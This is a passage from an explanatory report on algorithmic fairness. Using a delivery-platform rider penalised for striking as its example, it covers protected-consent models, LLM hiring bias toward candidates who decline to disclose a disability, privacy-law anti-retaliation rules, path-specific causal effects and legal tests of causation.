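The restriction alone is too weak to test for penalties, because it limits only how accurate the predictions for non-sharers can be. Predictions of $104,000 and $24,000 for the third customer both satisfy it, because the first is too high and the second too low by the same $40,000. An auditor should instead check that non-sharers receive the prediction based on b alone.

Leemann and colleagues also prove that a protected-consent model has no greater expected error than the best model that ignores the optional data. This guarantee does not cover revenue. If the insurer charged exactly what the protected-consent model predicts, it would collect $32,000 from these customers and pay out $72,000. Whenever non-sharers cost more than average, the insurer has to absorb the difference, offer smaller discounts for sharing or raise prices generally.

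This rule would stop the unraveling among the new riders after one round. Riders who declined to share would always score 50, so those with records above 50 would share and the rest would have no reason to. Some riders would therefore do better by hiding a bad record. To ensure that nobody ever gains by withholding, the platform would have to treat every refusal as the worst possible record.

### Training with blank copies

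Leemann and colleagues build such a model by changing the training data. For each person who shared, they add a copy of that person's row with the same outcome but the optional value left blank. In the insurance example, the blank rows then have costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, which average $24,000. A blank no longer distinguishes people who refused from everyone else with the same basic information.

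With several optional inputs, the method needs a copy of a person's record for every combination of blanks, so someone who shared five inputs has 32 versions. The training program can draw these versions at random to keep the dataset from growing. Leemann and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest expected error on the altered data has exactly the protected-consent property. For a simple method that averages outcomes, they also show that the expected squared gap from that ideal shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training samples, though the bound on the gap doubles with each added optional input. A trained model may still fall short of the lowest expected error, so an auditor would need to measure its gap directly.

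They tested the method on eight real datasets using random forests, which combine many decision trees. For three of those datasets, the table gives the proportion of non-sharers for whom each model predicted the favourable outcome.

| Prediction task and withheld input | Model without the optional input | Blanks filled with zero | Blank copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, glucose level | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
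| Reoffending, number of prior offences | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| High income, education | 13.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |

Replacing missing values with zero penalized non-sharers by as much as 18 percentage points, and adding the copies removed almost all of that penalty. This is indirect evidence about real refusals, because in six of the datasets the researchers created the gaps themselves and made the chance of a gap depend on the hidden value. The other two datasets, about a water treatment plant and sick horses, already had gaps, but not because anyone had refused consent.

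The method reduces accuracy somewhat. In a test where people withheld data only when it helped them, the error rate for predicting diabetes was 29.3 per cent without glucose levels, 26.6 per cent with the protected model and 23.4 per cent with the ordinary one. For predicting reoffending, the corresponding rates were 42.9, 40.9 and 36.7 per cent. Across the three tasks in the table, the protected model kept between about a tenth and just under half of the accuracy gain from the optional data. In a separate test on reoffending with five optional inputs, it kept about nine-tenths of the gain, but the full set of copies made the training data 7.6 times as large.

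### Candidates who decline to state a disability

Language models can also treat a refusal as information, even without training on an employer's records. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five models to choose one of three job candidates. The candidates had the same name, gender and race, and the prompt described their qualifications as similar. One said they had a disability or had had one in the past, one said they had never had one, and one answered "I do not want to answer". This is a three-way version of a paired-input test, which changes one fact and compares the results.

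The experiment tested GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. It used 320 first names, three prompt wordings and 16 occupations, from cashier to software developer, in fields where disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. It had about 102,000 samples, with the candidates in random order.

In every occupation, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Llama and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. Kamruzzaman and Kim used chi-squared tests, which measure how far the choices depart from those an unbiased chooser would make. The statistic ranged from about 47,000 for Gemma to 128,000 for Qwen, and was 381,000 for all the models combined. With three options, anything above about 6 would be statistically significant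 at the usual level.

These figures rule out chance, but they overstate how much a refusal would matter in ordinary hiring. The models had to pick one of three nearly identical people, so even a slight preference could decide every choice. A real application would also contain a work history. All five models are small and were released in 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

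Protected consent would be the wrong remedy here because it lets people who share favorable information do better than people who share nothing. That is reasonable for a driving record, but an employer has no legitimate reason to prefer a candidate for reporting no disability. The employer should not give the model candidates' answers about disability.

### California's ban on retaliation

California forbids businesses to discriminate against consumers because they exercised a right under the state's privacy act. The statute, reproduced in Prighter's *Consumers’ Right of No Retaliation Following Opt Out*, lists higher prices, worse service and retaliation against employees, job applicants and independent contractors as forms of discrimination. Riders who work for a platform could therefore be protected even if it treats them as self-employed.

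The protected rights include deleting data and opting out of its sale. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), add opting out of certain automated decisions. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The act gives people no general right to leave a question blank, so Ana would probably be better protected if she formally asked the platform to limit its use of her location than if she just switched location sharing off.

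A business may still charge different prices or offer different service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data. In one of the CPPA's examples, a grocery store removes a customer from its loyalty programme after she opts out of the sale of her data. This is unlawful unless the store can show that the lost discounts are reasonably related to the value of her data to the store. The store's motive makes no difference in the example. A business can choose how to value the data, with options including marginal value, average value and profit, but it must document its method.

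A company might argue that data is valuable partly because it improves predictions, and charge people who withhold it more to make up for the loss. That argument would not justify charging them more because a model had learned that people who refuse are worse customers. The exception also concerns prices and services, so a platform would struggle to use it to defend ranking a worker lower.

The CPPA's rules require businesses to keep records of privacy requests for at least 24 months. Businesses may not use these records for anything other than recordkeeping, except as reasonably necessary to review and modify their compliance processes. A business therefore can't use its list of opt-outs in a scoring model, but it can probably use the list to check whether the model penalizes the people on it. The rules also restrict sharing the records with third parties, so an outside auditor might have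 to work as the business's contractor.

### Refusal under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent general ban on retaliation. It protects people who refuse mainly by requiring that consent be freely given to be valid. Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators must consider whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to data processing that is not necessary to carry out the contract. According to Recital 42, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

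A penalty for refusing can therefore invalidate the consent of the people who agreed. If the delivery platform takes ten points from riders who decline to share their location, it may have no lawful basis for using the location of those who agreed. This applies only if the platform relies on consent. It could instead claim that it needs the data to perform its contract with riders or to pursue a legitimate interest. Riders could then dispute that the data was necessary and, if the platform relied on a legitimate interest, object to the processing.

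The EU's Court of Justice allowed some difference in treatment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It said that users must be able to refuse data processing that a service does not need, without giving up the service entirely. The company could offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". This resembles California's exception for the value of data, though the court did not say how to calculate the fee.

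The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. If the platform enters zero kilometres because Ana switched off location sharing, the record is false and she can demand a correction. If it records her location as missing, the entry is accurate, so the accuracy requirement does not stop the model from taking ten points off.

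## Separating forbidden from permitted causal paths

The platform's original score had a single input, so a strike could lower it only by adding late cancellations. Most scores have several inputs. A strike may change more than one of them, and the law may allow some of those changes to count. Suppose the platform starts counting deliveries as well:

S = 50 + 0.5D − 5C

S is the score, D the number of deliveries a rider completed and C the number of late cancellations. For a rider with 100 deliveries, this formula gives the same result as the old one. Without the strike, Ana would have had 100 deliveries and one late cancellation, for a score of 95. The strike raises C to 3. It also lowers D to 80, because she makes no deliveries while she is out. Her score falls to 75, and she still needs 90 to book first.

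### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly. Let A be 1 if a rider went on strike and 0 if not. The graph has two paths:

A → C → S

A → D → S

C and D are mediators, variables through which a cause acts on an outcome. No arrow goes directly from A to S because the formula has no input for strikes. Leaving out an arrow from C to D assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a late cancellation on a rider's record does not itself reduce the deliveries the rider makes.

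A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person if one fact had been different. C(1) is the number of late cancellations a rider would have after striking, and C(0) is the number without the strike. D(1) and D(0) are the corresponding values of D. For Ana, C(1) is 3, C(0) is 1, D(1) is 80 and D(0) is 100. A score can also combine values from the two cases, such as C(1) and D(0). Ana could never have that record, since she either went on strike or did not, but the formula gives it a score of 85.

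### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In the table, S(a, c, d) is the score of a rider with strike status a, c late cancellations and d deliveries.

| Effect | Definition | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Total | S(1, C(1), D(1)) − S(0, C(0), D(0)) | 75 − 95 = −20 |
| Controlled direct | S(1, c, d) − S(0, c, d), for chosen c and d | 0 |
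| Natural direct | S(1, C(0), D(0)) − S(0, C(0), D(0)) | 95 − 95 = 0 |
| Natural indirect | S(0, C(1), D(1)) − S(0, C(0), D(0)) | 75 − 95 = −20 |
| Path-specific, through C | S(0, C(1), D(0)) − S(0, C(0), D(0)) | 85 − 95 = −10 |
| Path-specific, through D | S(0, C(0), D(1)) − S(0, C(0), D(0)) | 85 − 95 = −10 |

For a group of riders, each effect is the average of these differences.

The natural and controlled direct effects differ in the values at which they hold the mediators. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when given the drug. The natural direct effect keeps aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, so the drug has no effect. The controlled direct effect can set aspirin at any level, and the drug works when the patient takes aspirin. For Ana, both direct effects are zero because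 the formula does not include A.

Pearl links the natural direct effect to a 1996 appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". By that test the platform has not penalized Ana. The whole penalty is indirect, since changing only her strike status does not change the formula's result.

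Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which variables are in the graph. An auditor without delivery data would have to draw an arrow from A to S and would report the ten points lost through deliveries as a direct effect of striking.

### The missing four points

In the first formula, the effects of the two paths add up to the total. Now suppose the platform penalizes late cancellations more heavily for riders with few deliveries:

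S = 50 + 0.5D − 5C − 0.1 × C × (100 − D)

| | 100 deliveries | 80 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 late cancellation | 95 | 83 |
| 3 late cancellations | 85 | 69 |

The strike moves Ana from the top left to the bottom right, a total effect of −26 points. Changing only her cancellations lowers her score by 10 points, and changing only her deliveries lowers it by 12. The remaining four points come from the new term, which deducts 0.1 × 2 × 20 points for her two extra cancellations and 20 missing deliveries. This deduction appears only when both change. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) describes such an interaction as the amount by which a joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones, which here is 69 − 85 − 83 + 95 = −4.

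Pearl proved that, with or without interactions, the total effect equals the effect along one set of paths minus the effect of reversing the change along the others. Ana loses ten points through cancellations. Restoring her deliveries would raise her actual score from 69 to 85, a gain of 16, so the total effect is −10 − 16 = −26 points. Simply adding the separate effects of the two sets of paths gives the total only in special cases such as linear models.

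An auditor therefore has two defensible figures for how much the strike cancellations lowered Ana's score. They would have lowered it by ten points had her deliveries stayed at 100. Removing them from her actual record raises it from 69 to 83, or 14 points. If the law requires the platform to undo their full effect, 14 is the better figure, and a certificate that reported only the ten would understate the penalty.

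Strikes and leave also vary in length, but most definitions compare only two states. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) defines effects along each path for continuous attributes, using the rate at which the prediction changes. Suppose each day of Ana's two-day strike adds one cancellation and removes ten deliveries. At the start, her score is falling by 11 points a day, five through cancellations and six through deliveries. By the end, it is falling by 15 points a day, seven through cancellations and eight through deliveries. A test on very short strikes would therefore miss part of the penalty for longer ones.

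### Who decides which path is forbidden

An auditor cannot determine from the causal graph or the data which paths the law forbids. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, say that this choice requires input from policymakers, legal experts or the public. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. Leaving the decision to an institution is risky when that institution is the one being audited.

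The answer can also differ between two decisions based on the same figure. American family-leave rules generally let an employer withhold a bonus for a sales target that a worker missed because of leave, provided it treats comparable kinds of leave the same way. The rules do not let the employer add attendance points for that leave. Similarly, a platform would not normally have to pay Ana for the 20 deliveries she didn't make, but that doesn't mean it may use them to lower her place in next month's queue.

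Under the first formula, whether she can book first depends on which paths are forbidden. If only the path through cancellations is forbidden, the platform corrects C to 1 and her score becomes 85, which is still too low. If the path through deliveries is forbidden too, her score becomes 95, which is high enough. The Bologna court objected to a ranking that ignored the reasons for riders' absences, and that objection seems to cover deliveries they did not make as well as sessions they missed.

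The effect of a permitted path may also grow over time. Losing early booking leaves Ana with fewer shifts, so she may complete fewer deliveries the next month. Even after the strike drops off her record, with one late cancellation she needs 90 deliveries to score 90. If booking late reduces her deliveries by more than ten a month, she can stay below the threshold indefinitely. A causal graph of this kind cannot contain a loop, so the auditor needs separate nodes for each month's deliveries and score. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) extends path-specific methods to decisions and their later effects.

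The best-known example of a permitted path comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 34 per cent of female applicants, but it admitted men and women at about the same rate within departments (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). Women had applied more often to departments with higher rejection rates. Researchers usually treat this path, from sex through choice of department to admission, as fair.

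Ashurst and colleagues warn against labeling a path permitted when a learned model produces the outcome, because training can add a forbidden effect to that path. Suppose a supervisor rates riders by awarding half a point per delivery and deducting ten points from every striker, and the platform trains a model to predict the ratings from deliveries alone. Half the riders strike, each striker loses 20 deliveries, and deliveries otherwise have a variance of 100. Least squares then sets the weight on deliveries at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Striking therefore lowers a rider's predicted rating by 15 points through deliveries, and five of those points come from the supervisor's deduction. Ashurst and colleagues would detect this by comparing the effect along the path in the model's predictions, 15 points, with the effect along the same path in the ratings, ten points. They add that a method that suppresses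 the effect along a forbidden path can shift it onto a permitted one.

### Four definitions of a fair decision

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute, and everything that follows from it, been different. This definition forbids every causal path from the attribute to the decision, so the platform would have to score Ana at 95. According to *FairPFN* (2025), the original method also required full knowledge of the causal model, which few auditors have.

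Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, instead require that changing the value of a variable someone has designated as a proxy have no effect on the decision. If late cancellations were the proxy, the platform would have to stop counting them, and Ben's four ordinary cancellations would no longer hurt him. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this approach discards legitimate information along with the forbidden effect.

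Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 method limits the average effect along forbidden paths, usually to about zero, and otherwise fits the training data as closely as possible. To score a new person, it averages over the variables that carry the forbidden effect, so it would ignore Ana's own cancellations. Nabi and colleagues' 2019 method avoids that averaging by training on past and new cases together, but the platform would have to retrain the model whenever new riders arrived.

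Chiappa and Gillam correct the affected variables and keep the rest of the information in them. If only the path through cancellations is forbidden, they would subtract the two cancellations caused by the strike, leave deliveries at 80 and score Ana at 85. In a linear model, this is the same as correcting the count. This method suits the platform best of the four, because it still counts Ben's ordinary cancellations but does not penalize riders for strike cancellations.

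An average effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals, because a model might raise half the strikers' scores by ten points and lower the other half's by ten. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits the share of people whose decision would change along the forbidden paths. Nobody can observe both decisions for one person, so the paper uses an upper bound based on the overall rates of favourable decisions. If 95 per cent of riders would book first with the forbidden effect and 95 per cent without it, this bound is 19 per cent. Simple counting gives a tighter limit of ten per cent, because at most five per cent could lose priority and five per cent gain it. The paper's bound also reaches zero only when everyone receives the same decision, so it is more useful as a training penalty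 than as a figure in a certificate.

### Changing a person's race and changing an act

Counterfactual definitions are hard to apply to race because nobody can change a person's race, and it is unclear what else would change with it. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) summarize this well-known problem with the statistician Paul Holland's slogan, "no causation without manipulation". They cite a 2020 paper by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that many features shown in causal graphs as effects of a social category are part of what makes up the category. If so, the category cannot be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. Researchers sometimes study perceived race instead, for example by changing the name on a job application.

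The objection is weaker for a strike, because a strike has a date and there is a record from before it. Ana could have worked on the days of the strike, and striking is not part of the definition of having three late cancellations.

"Had Ana not gone on strike" is ambiguous. If she had worked her booked shifts in a normal week, she would have scored 95. If she had never booked those shifts, she would have had one late cancellation and 80 deliveries, for a score of 85. If she alone had worked while her colleagues were out, she might have picked up extra orders and finished with 110 deliveries and a score of 100. The strike therefore lowered her score by 20, 10 or 25 points, depending on the alternative. Standard methods rule out the third case by assuming that one person's act does not affect another's outcome, an assumption that strikes violate.

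The fairest comparison for Ana seems to be a normal week of work, because it removes both her strike and its effects. For a worker who complained of discrimination, the comparison should be a case where the worker suffered the same treatment but did not complain, rather than one where the treatment never happened. An auditor has to state the comparison before calculating anything.

### What can be calculated and what must be estimated

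An auditor can rerun a model's scoring formula but not a manager's judgment, so with a model, only the protected act's effect on the inputs is uncertain. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) add the model's output to the causal graph as a function of its inputs. An auditor who has a delivery platform's formula can calculate the exact score for a rider with three late cancellations and 100 deliveries, even if no rider has ever had that record.

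This requires the model version in use at the time and the exact inputs it received. If managers override scores, the auditor also has to estimate the managers' part in the decision.

The simplest way to estimate how the strike changed the inputs is to compare strikers with riders who worked, but this can mislead if the two groups would have differed without the strike. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of an invented system that fires teachers. It fires 5.8 per cent of those assigned weak classes and 5.8 per cent of those assigned strong ones, so it looks fair. But the school's neighbourhood is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (the class assigned) and the outcome (the firing decision). After adjusting for neighbourhood, the chance of being fired is 13 per cent with a weak class and 4.4 per cent with a strong one.

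For riders, the adjustment would compare strikers with riders who worked and had similar earlier records, hours and districts. This works only if each comparison group includes both strikers and non-strikers, and no unrecorded factor affects both striking and the inputs.

If the score is linear, the auditor needs only the average number of late cancellations with and without the strike to calculate the average effect of the path through C. If cancellations and deliveries interact, the auditor must also know which values of C(1) occur together with which values of D(0). Even a perfect experiment could not show this, because no one can observe both values for the same rider. Researchers usually assume that C(1) and D(0) are independent after adjusting for recorded background. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists an independence assumption of this kind as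 one of three for estimating path-specific effects.

A dated log can replace some of these assumptions. The auditor can subtract Ana's strike cancellations to find her own C(0), provided she would not have cancelled on those days anyway. D(0) is harder to find, because the log cannot show how many deliveries she would have made if she had not gone on strike.

### The recanting witness

Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers could estimate. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005) for graphs without hidden common causes. In general, researchers cannot estimate the effect when a variable on a chosen path also influences the outcome through a path outside the chosen set.

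Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which threatens survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to know the drug's effect on survival with antibiotic use held at the level it would have had without the drug. Pneumonia must then take its value with the drug where it affects survival directly, and its value without the drug where it determines antibiotic use. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. Headaches, another side effect, do not create this problem because in the graph they affect survival only through painkillers.

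The same obstacle appears on the platform if late cancellations reduce deliveries. Suppose the app offers fewer orders to riders who cancel, so that each late cancellation costs ten deliveries and D = 110 − 10C. Ana still goes from one cancellation and 100 deliveries to three and 80, but her deliveries now fall because of her cancellations:

A → C → S

A → C → D → S

Suppose also that the law forbids the deduction for strike cancellations but lets the score reflect deliveries. To isolate the forbidden path, the auditor must use C(1) in the formula together with the deliveries that go with C(0). The next table shows this calculation for two platforms that use the formula with the interaction, each with two equal-sized groups of riders.

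| Platform and group | Cancellations without strike | Cancellations with strike | Deliveries without strike | Score without strike | Score with forbidden path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, first half | 1 | 3 | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| North, second half | 3 | 5 | 80 | 69 | 55 |
| South, first half | 1 | 5 | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| South, second half | 3 | 3 | 80 | 69 | 69 |

If nobody strikes, half the riders at each platform have one late cancellation and half have three. If everyone strikes, half have three and half have five. An experiment that assigned riders to strike at random would therefore produce identical results at the two platforms. But the average score falls along the forbidden path by 12 points at North, from 82 to 70, and by 10 at South, from 82 to 72. An auditor cannot determine from such experimental data which figure is right.

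With the linear formula, the fall would be ten points at both, because only average cancellations would matter. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result.

Dated logs would help here too, by showing that South's more reliable riders each cancelled four shifts because of the strike and that the others cancelled none, perhaps because they had nothing booked. The problem also disappears if the law treats both branches the same way. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out which comparisons remain possible in a graph of this type, and it follows that an auditor can estimate the combined effect of all paths through cancellations.

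*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead changes the definition of the effect, so that researchers can estimate it even when there is a recanting witness. But any quantity calculated from the data alone must be the same at North and South, so it cannot equal the average fall in riders' scores at both. A certificate that used such a measure would have to explain what that measure represents.

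### Unmeasured common causes

Riders who are unhappy with their pay may be more likely to strike and may also make fewer deliveries before and after the strike. If nobody recorded their unhappiness, comparing strikers with riders who worked would overstate the strike's effect.

An auditor can ask how large this error would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the estimate that Ana would have made 100 deliveries comes from similar riders who worked. With one late cancellation under the linear formula, she needs only 90 deliveries to reach 90 points. The finding that she lost early booking because of the strike therefore holds unless the estimate is more than about 11 per cent too high. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.1 in either direction, she would have made between 91 and 110 deliveries and scored between 90.5 and 100. With a factor of 1.2, her score could be as low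 as about 86.7, so the finding would no longer be secure.

*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) applies this idea to more general causal questions. It limits how far an unobservable average outcome may differ from the observed one, then derives upper and lower bounds on the effect. The method works for yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes rescaled to lie between zero and one. The right limit cannot be learned from the data, but when the protected act has a known date, differences from before that date can serve as a benchmark. If the future strikers made 97 deliveries in the month before the strike and otherwise similar riders made 100, a limit of a factor of 1.1 would allow a hidden difference much larger than the visible one.

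*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) bounds fairness measures across the causal models that could have generated the data. It applies the method to COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and warns that different definitions of counterfactual fairness can lead to different conclusions. An auditor who sees the results before choosing a definition could therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

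*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that one version of path-dependent counterfactual fairness implies a set of inequalities that the observed data must satisfy, even when there is hidden confounding. If the data violate any of them, the process is not fair in this sense, given the assumed causal graph. An unfair process could also satisfy the inequalities, so satisfying them does not prove fairness.

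A more ambitious approach uses indirect measurements of the hidden cause. If that cause is unhappiness with pay, these might be survey answers and messages to the support desk. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways to use such measurements to estimate a path-specific effect when there are both recanting witnesses and unmeasured common causes. The methods avoid the recanting witness problem by estimating the effect along a path that bypasses the witness, such as the strike's effect on deliveries that doesn't pass through cancellations. They require new assumptions about how the measurements relate to the hidden cause. A platform that mined support messages for signs of discontent could also create a new danger for riders.

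The graph may also be wrong. Data alone often fit several graphs with arrows in different directions, as Zuo and colleagues explain, and even background knowledge may not settle which is right. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) runs the same fairness analysis on graphs that different algorithms infer from heart-failure data. The platform is better able to choose the right graph because its engineers can look up whether the app offers fewer orders to riders who cancel.

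### The cost of enforcing a causal criterion

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness criteria can harm the people they are meant to help. They simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which affected their preparation and test scores. The college could see only race and test scores. If it had to remove the effect of race that passed directly from opportunities to test scores, it had to give every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

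The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission. Under the criterion, their chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been if their race had been different. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If any test score could turn into any other when race changed, every applicant must therefore have the same maximum chance.

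That result assumes a finite set of possible records and a criterion that applies to each of them. It fails if race changes every score by the same amount, because the college could then use thresholds that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare for race. The effect is uniform in the rider example, since striking adds two late cancellations and removes 20 deliveries for any rider. With the linear formula and both paths forbidden, the platform could admit strikers to early booking at 70 points and everyone else at 90.

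Real strikes affect riders unequally. Suppose the strike adds between zero and four late cancellations per rider, and the platform records only the total but must remove the strike's effect on early booking. A striker with four cancellations might have had between zero and four without the strike, so her chance of early booking must be an average of the chances of riders with those totals. Their chances must in turn be averages over strikers with other totals. Only a lottery satisfies all these conditions. But if the platform records strike cancellations separately from ordinary ones, it can rank riders by the ordinary count, which the strike does not affect.

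A second, broader theorem states that, for almost every distribution of people, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that all the decision makers the theorem covers would prefer. Those decision makers must rank people within each group the same way and differ only in how much they value admitting the disadvantaged group. The value they place on people's actual and counterfactual records must also vary continuously, without a fixed relationship between the two, a condition that fails when a strike changes every record by the same amount.

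The exception makes sense for the platform. If strike cancellations don't predict a rider's future reliability, ignoring them is both fair and accurate. If strikers are likely to strike again, ignoring the strike will leave the platform with more empty shifts, and the theorem's point about cost becomes relevant. But protecting strikes by law already means accepting that they cost employers something.

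## How legal causation compares with causal inference

A path-specific effect measures how many points a rider lost because of a strike. A court instead has to decide, for example, whether the strike caused the platform to refuse Ana early booking. Each legal test of causation has a rough counterpart in causal inference research.

| Legal question | Nearest formal counterpart | Where the match breaks |
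|---|---|---|
| But-for cause: would the decision have been different without the act? | A counterfactual for one person | Courts have to decide on probabilities, and British courts can require more than a but-for link |
| Contributing factor: did the act have a share in the decision? | Theories of actual causation | The theories disagree about riders like Ben |
| Same-action defence: would the employer have done the same anyway? | Rerunning the decision without the act | The employer has to prove it, so gaps in the evidence hurt the employer |

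The examples here use the platform's original formula, which starts each rider at 100 points, subtracts five for each late cancellation, and lets riders with at least 90 points book first. A rider therefore loses early booking at the third late cancellation.

Of the legal tests for causation, the but-for test is the closest match to causal inference. Ana has three late cancellations and would have had one without the strike, so the strike changed her result. Sargeant and Magnusson divide legal causation into two questions, whether the consequence would have occurred but for the act and whether the act was a substantial enough cause to justify legal responsibility. Rerunning a formula answers only the first question.

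The same-action defence uses the same rerun, but the platform must prove what it would have done, which may differ from what its formula allowed. If managers usually waived the threshold for long-serving riders like Ben, his score of 80 in the rerun without the strike would not prove that the platform would have refused him.

### Ben and the theories of actual causation

Ben has four ordinary late cancellations and two from the strike, and any three would have been enough to refuse him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the but-for test, the strike did not cause his refusal, yet the formula counted his strike cancellations along with the rest. Theories of actual causation are meant to identify the causes of a particular event even when the but-for test fails.

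The best-known theory among lawyers is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. Ben's two strike cancellations and one of his ordinary ones make such a set. Together they bring his score down to 85, but the ordinary one alone would leave it at 95. The strike is therefore a NESS cause of Ben's refusal.

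The same is true of every striker the platform refuses, even one with 20 ordinary cancellations. NESS therefore fits the contributing-factor standard well if any real share in the decision is enough, but it fits poorly with the Second Circuit's reading in *Murray v. UBS*, under which Ben may lose because the platform would have refused him anyway.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a rival family of definitions that use causal models. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions. The first two test whether the result would depend on the act if some other facts were different. If Ben had only two ordinary cancellations, he would score 80 with the strike and 90 without it, so the strike is a cause under both versions.

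These versions can count strange things as causes. Halpern notes that if 17 people vote for one candidate, two for another and nobody for a third, the two dissenting voters count as causes of the winner's victory. His modified version no longer allows made-up facts. An analyst can change one suspected cause, or several together, but can hold other facts only as they actually were.

Under the modified version, whether the strike is part of a cause depends on how the analyst describes Ben's record. If his four ordinary cancellations are one variable, they caused the refusal by themselves, because without them he would have scored 90, and the strike is not part of any cause. If each ordinary cancellation is a separate variable, the strike and any two of them together form a cause, because removing all three raises his score to 90 and removing fewer does not.

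Halpern also shows that adding a variable for how the result came about can turn part of a cause into a full cause. He considers this a strength, since including the variable signals that the mechanism matters. But in a lawsuit, each side's expert could choose the variables that favored their client.

A graded measure avoids some of this all-or-nothing quality. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) assigns a responsibility of one half to each of two causes of a forest fire, where either alone would have been sufficient. If Ben's ordinary cancellations are treated as separate variables, the strike's responsibility for his refusal is one third, because reversing the result takes three changes. For Ana it is one, and for a striker with 20 ordinary cancellations it is 1/19. Such a measure could help a British tribunal separate a significant influence from a trivial one,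 though the law sets no numerical threshold.

### When one reason prevents another from operating

The theories are more useful when one sufficient reason stops another from taking effect, which philosophers call preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects every woman and checks credit only for men. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check and been rejected anyway. If she had had good credit, she would still have been rejected as a woman. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither her sex nor her credit caused the rejection. Halpern's modified definition holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so under this definition her sex was the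 cause.

The platform could treat Ben the same way by refusing all strikers and calculating scores only for everyone else. The strike would then be the actual cause of his refusal, because the platform would not have looked at his ordinary cancellations. He would still lose under *Nassar*, because his score would have ruled him out anyway, and a same-action defence would succeed for the same reason. He might do better to challenge the platform's failure to consider him, which would not have happened without the strike.

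A platform could also argue that preemption works in its favour. If its software read cancellations in date order and stopped at the third, Ben's earlier ordinary cancellations would have decided the outcome before the software reached the strike. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that a possible cause should count as preempted only if there is independent evidence for it. Program code that stopped at three would be such evidence. The platform's actual formula adds up all six cancellations, so it gives no reason to disregard the strike.

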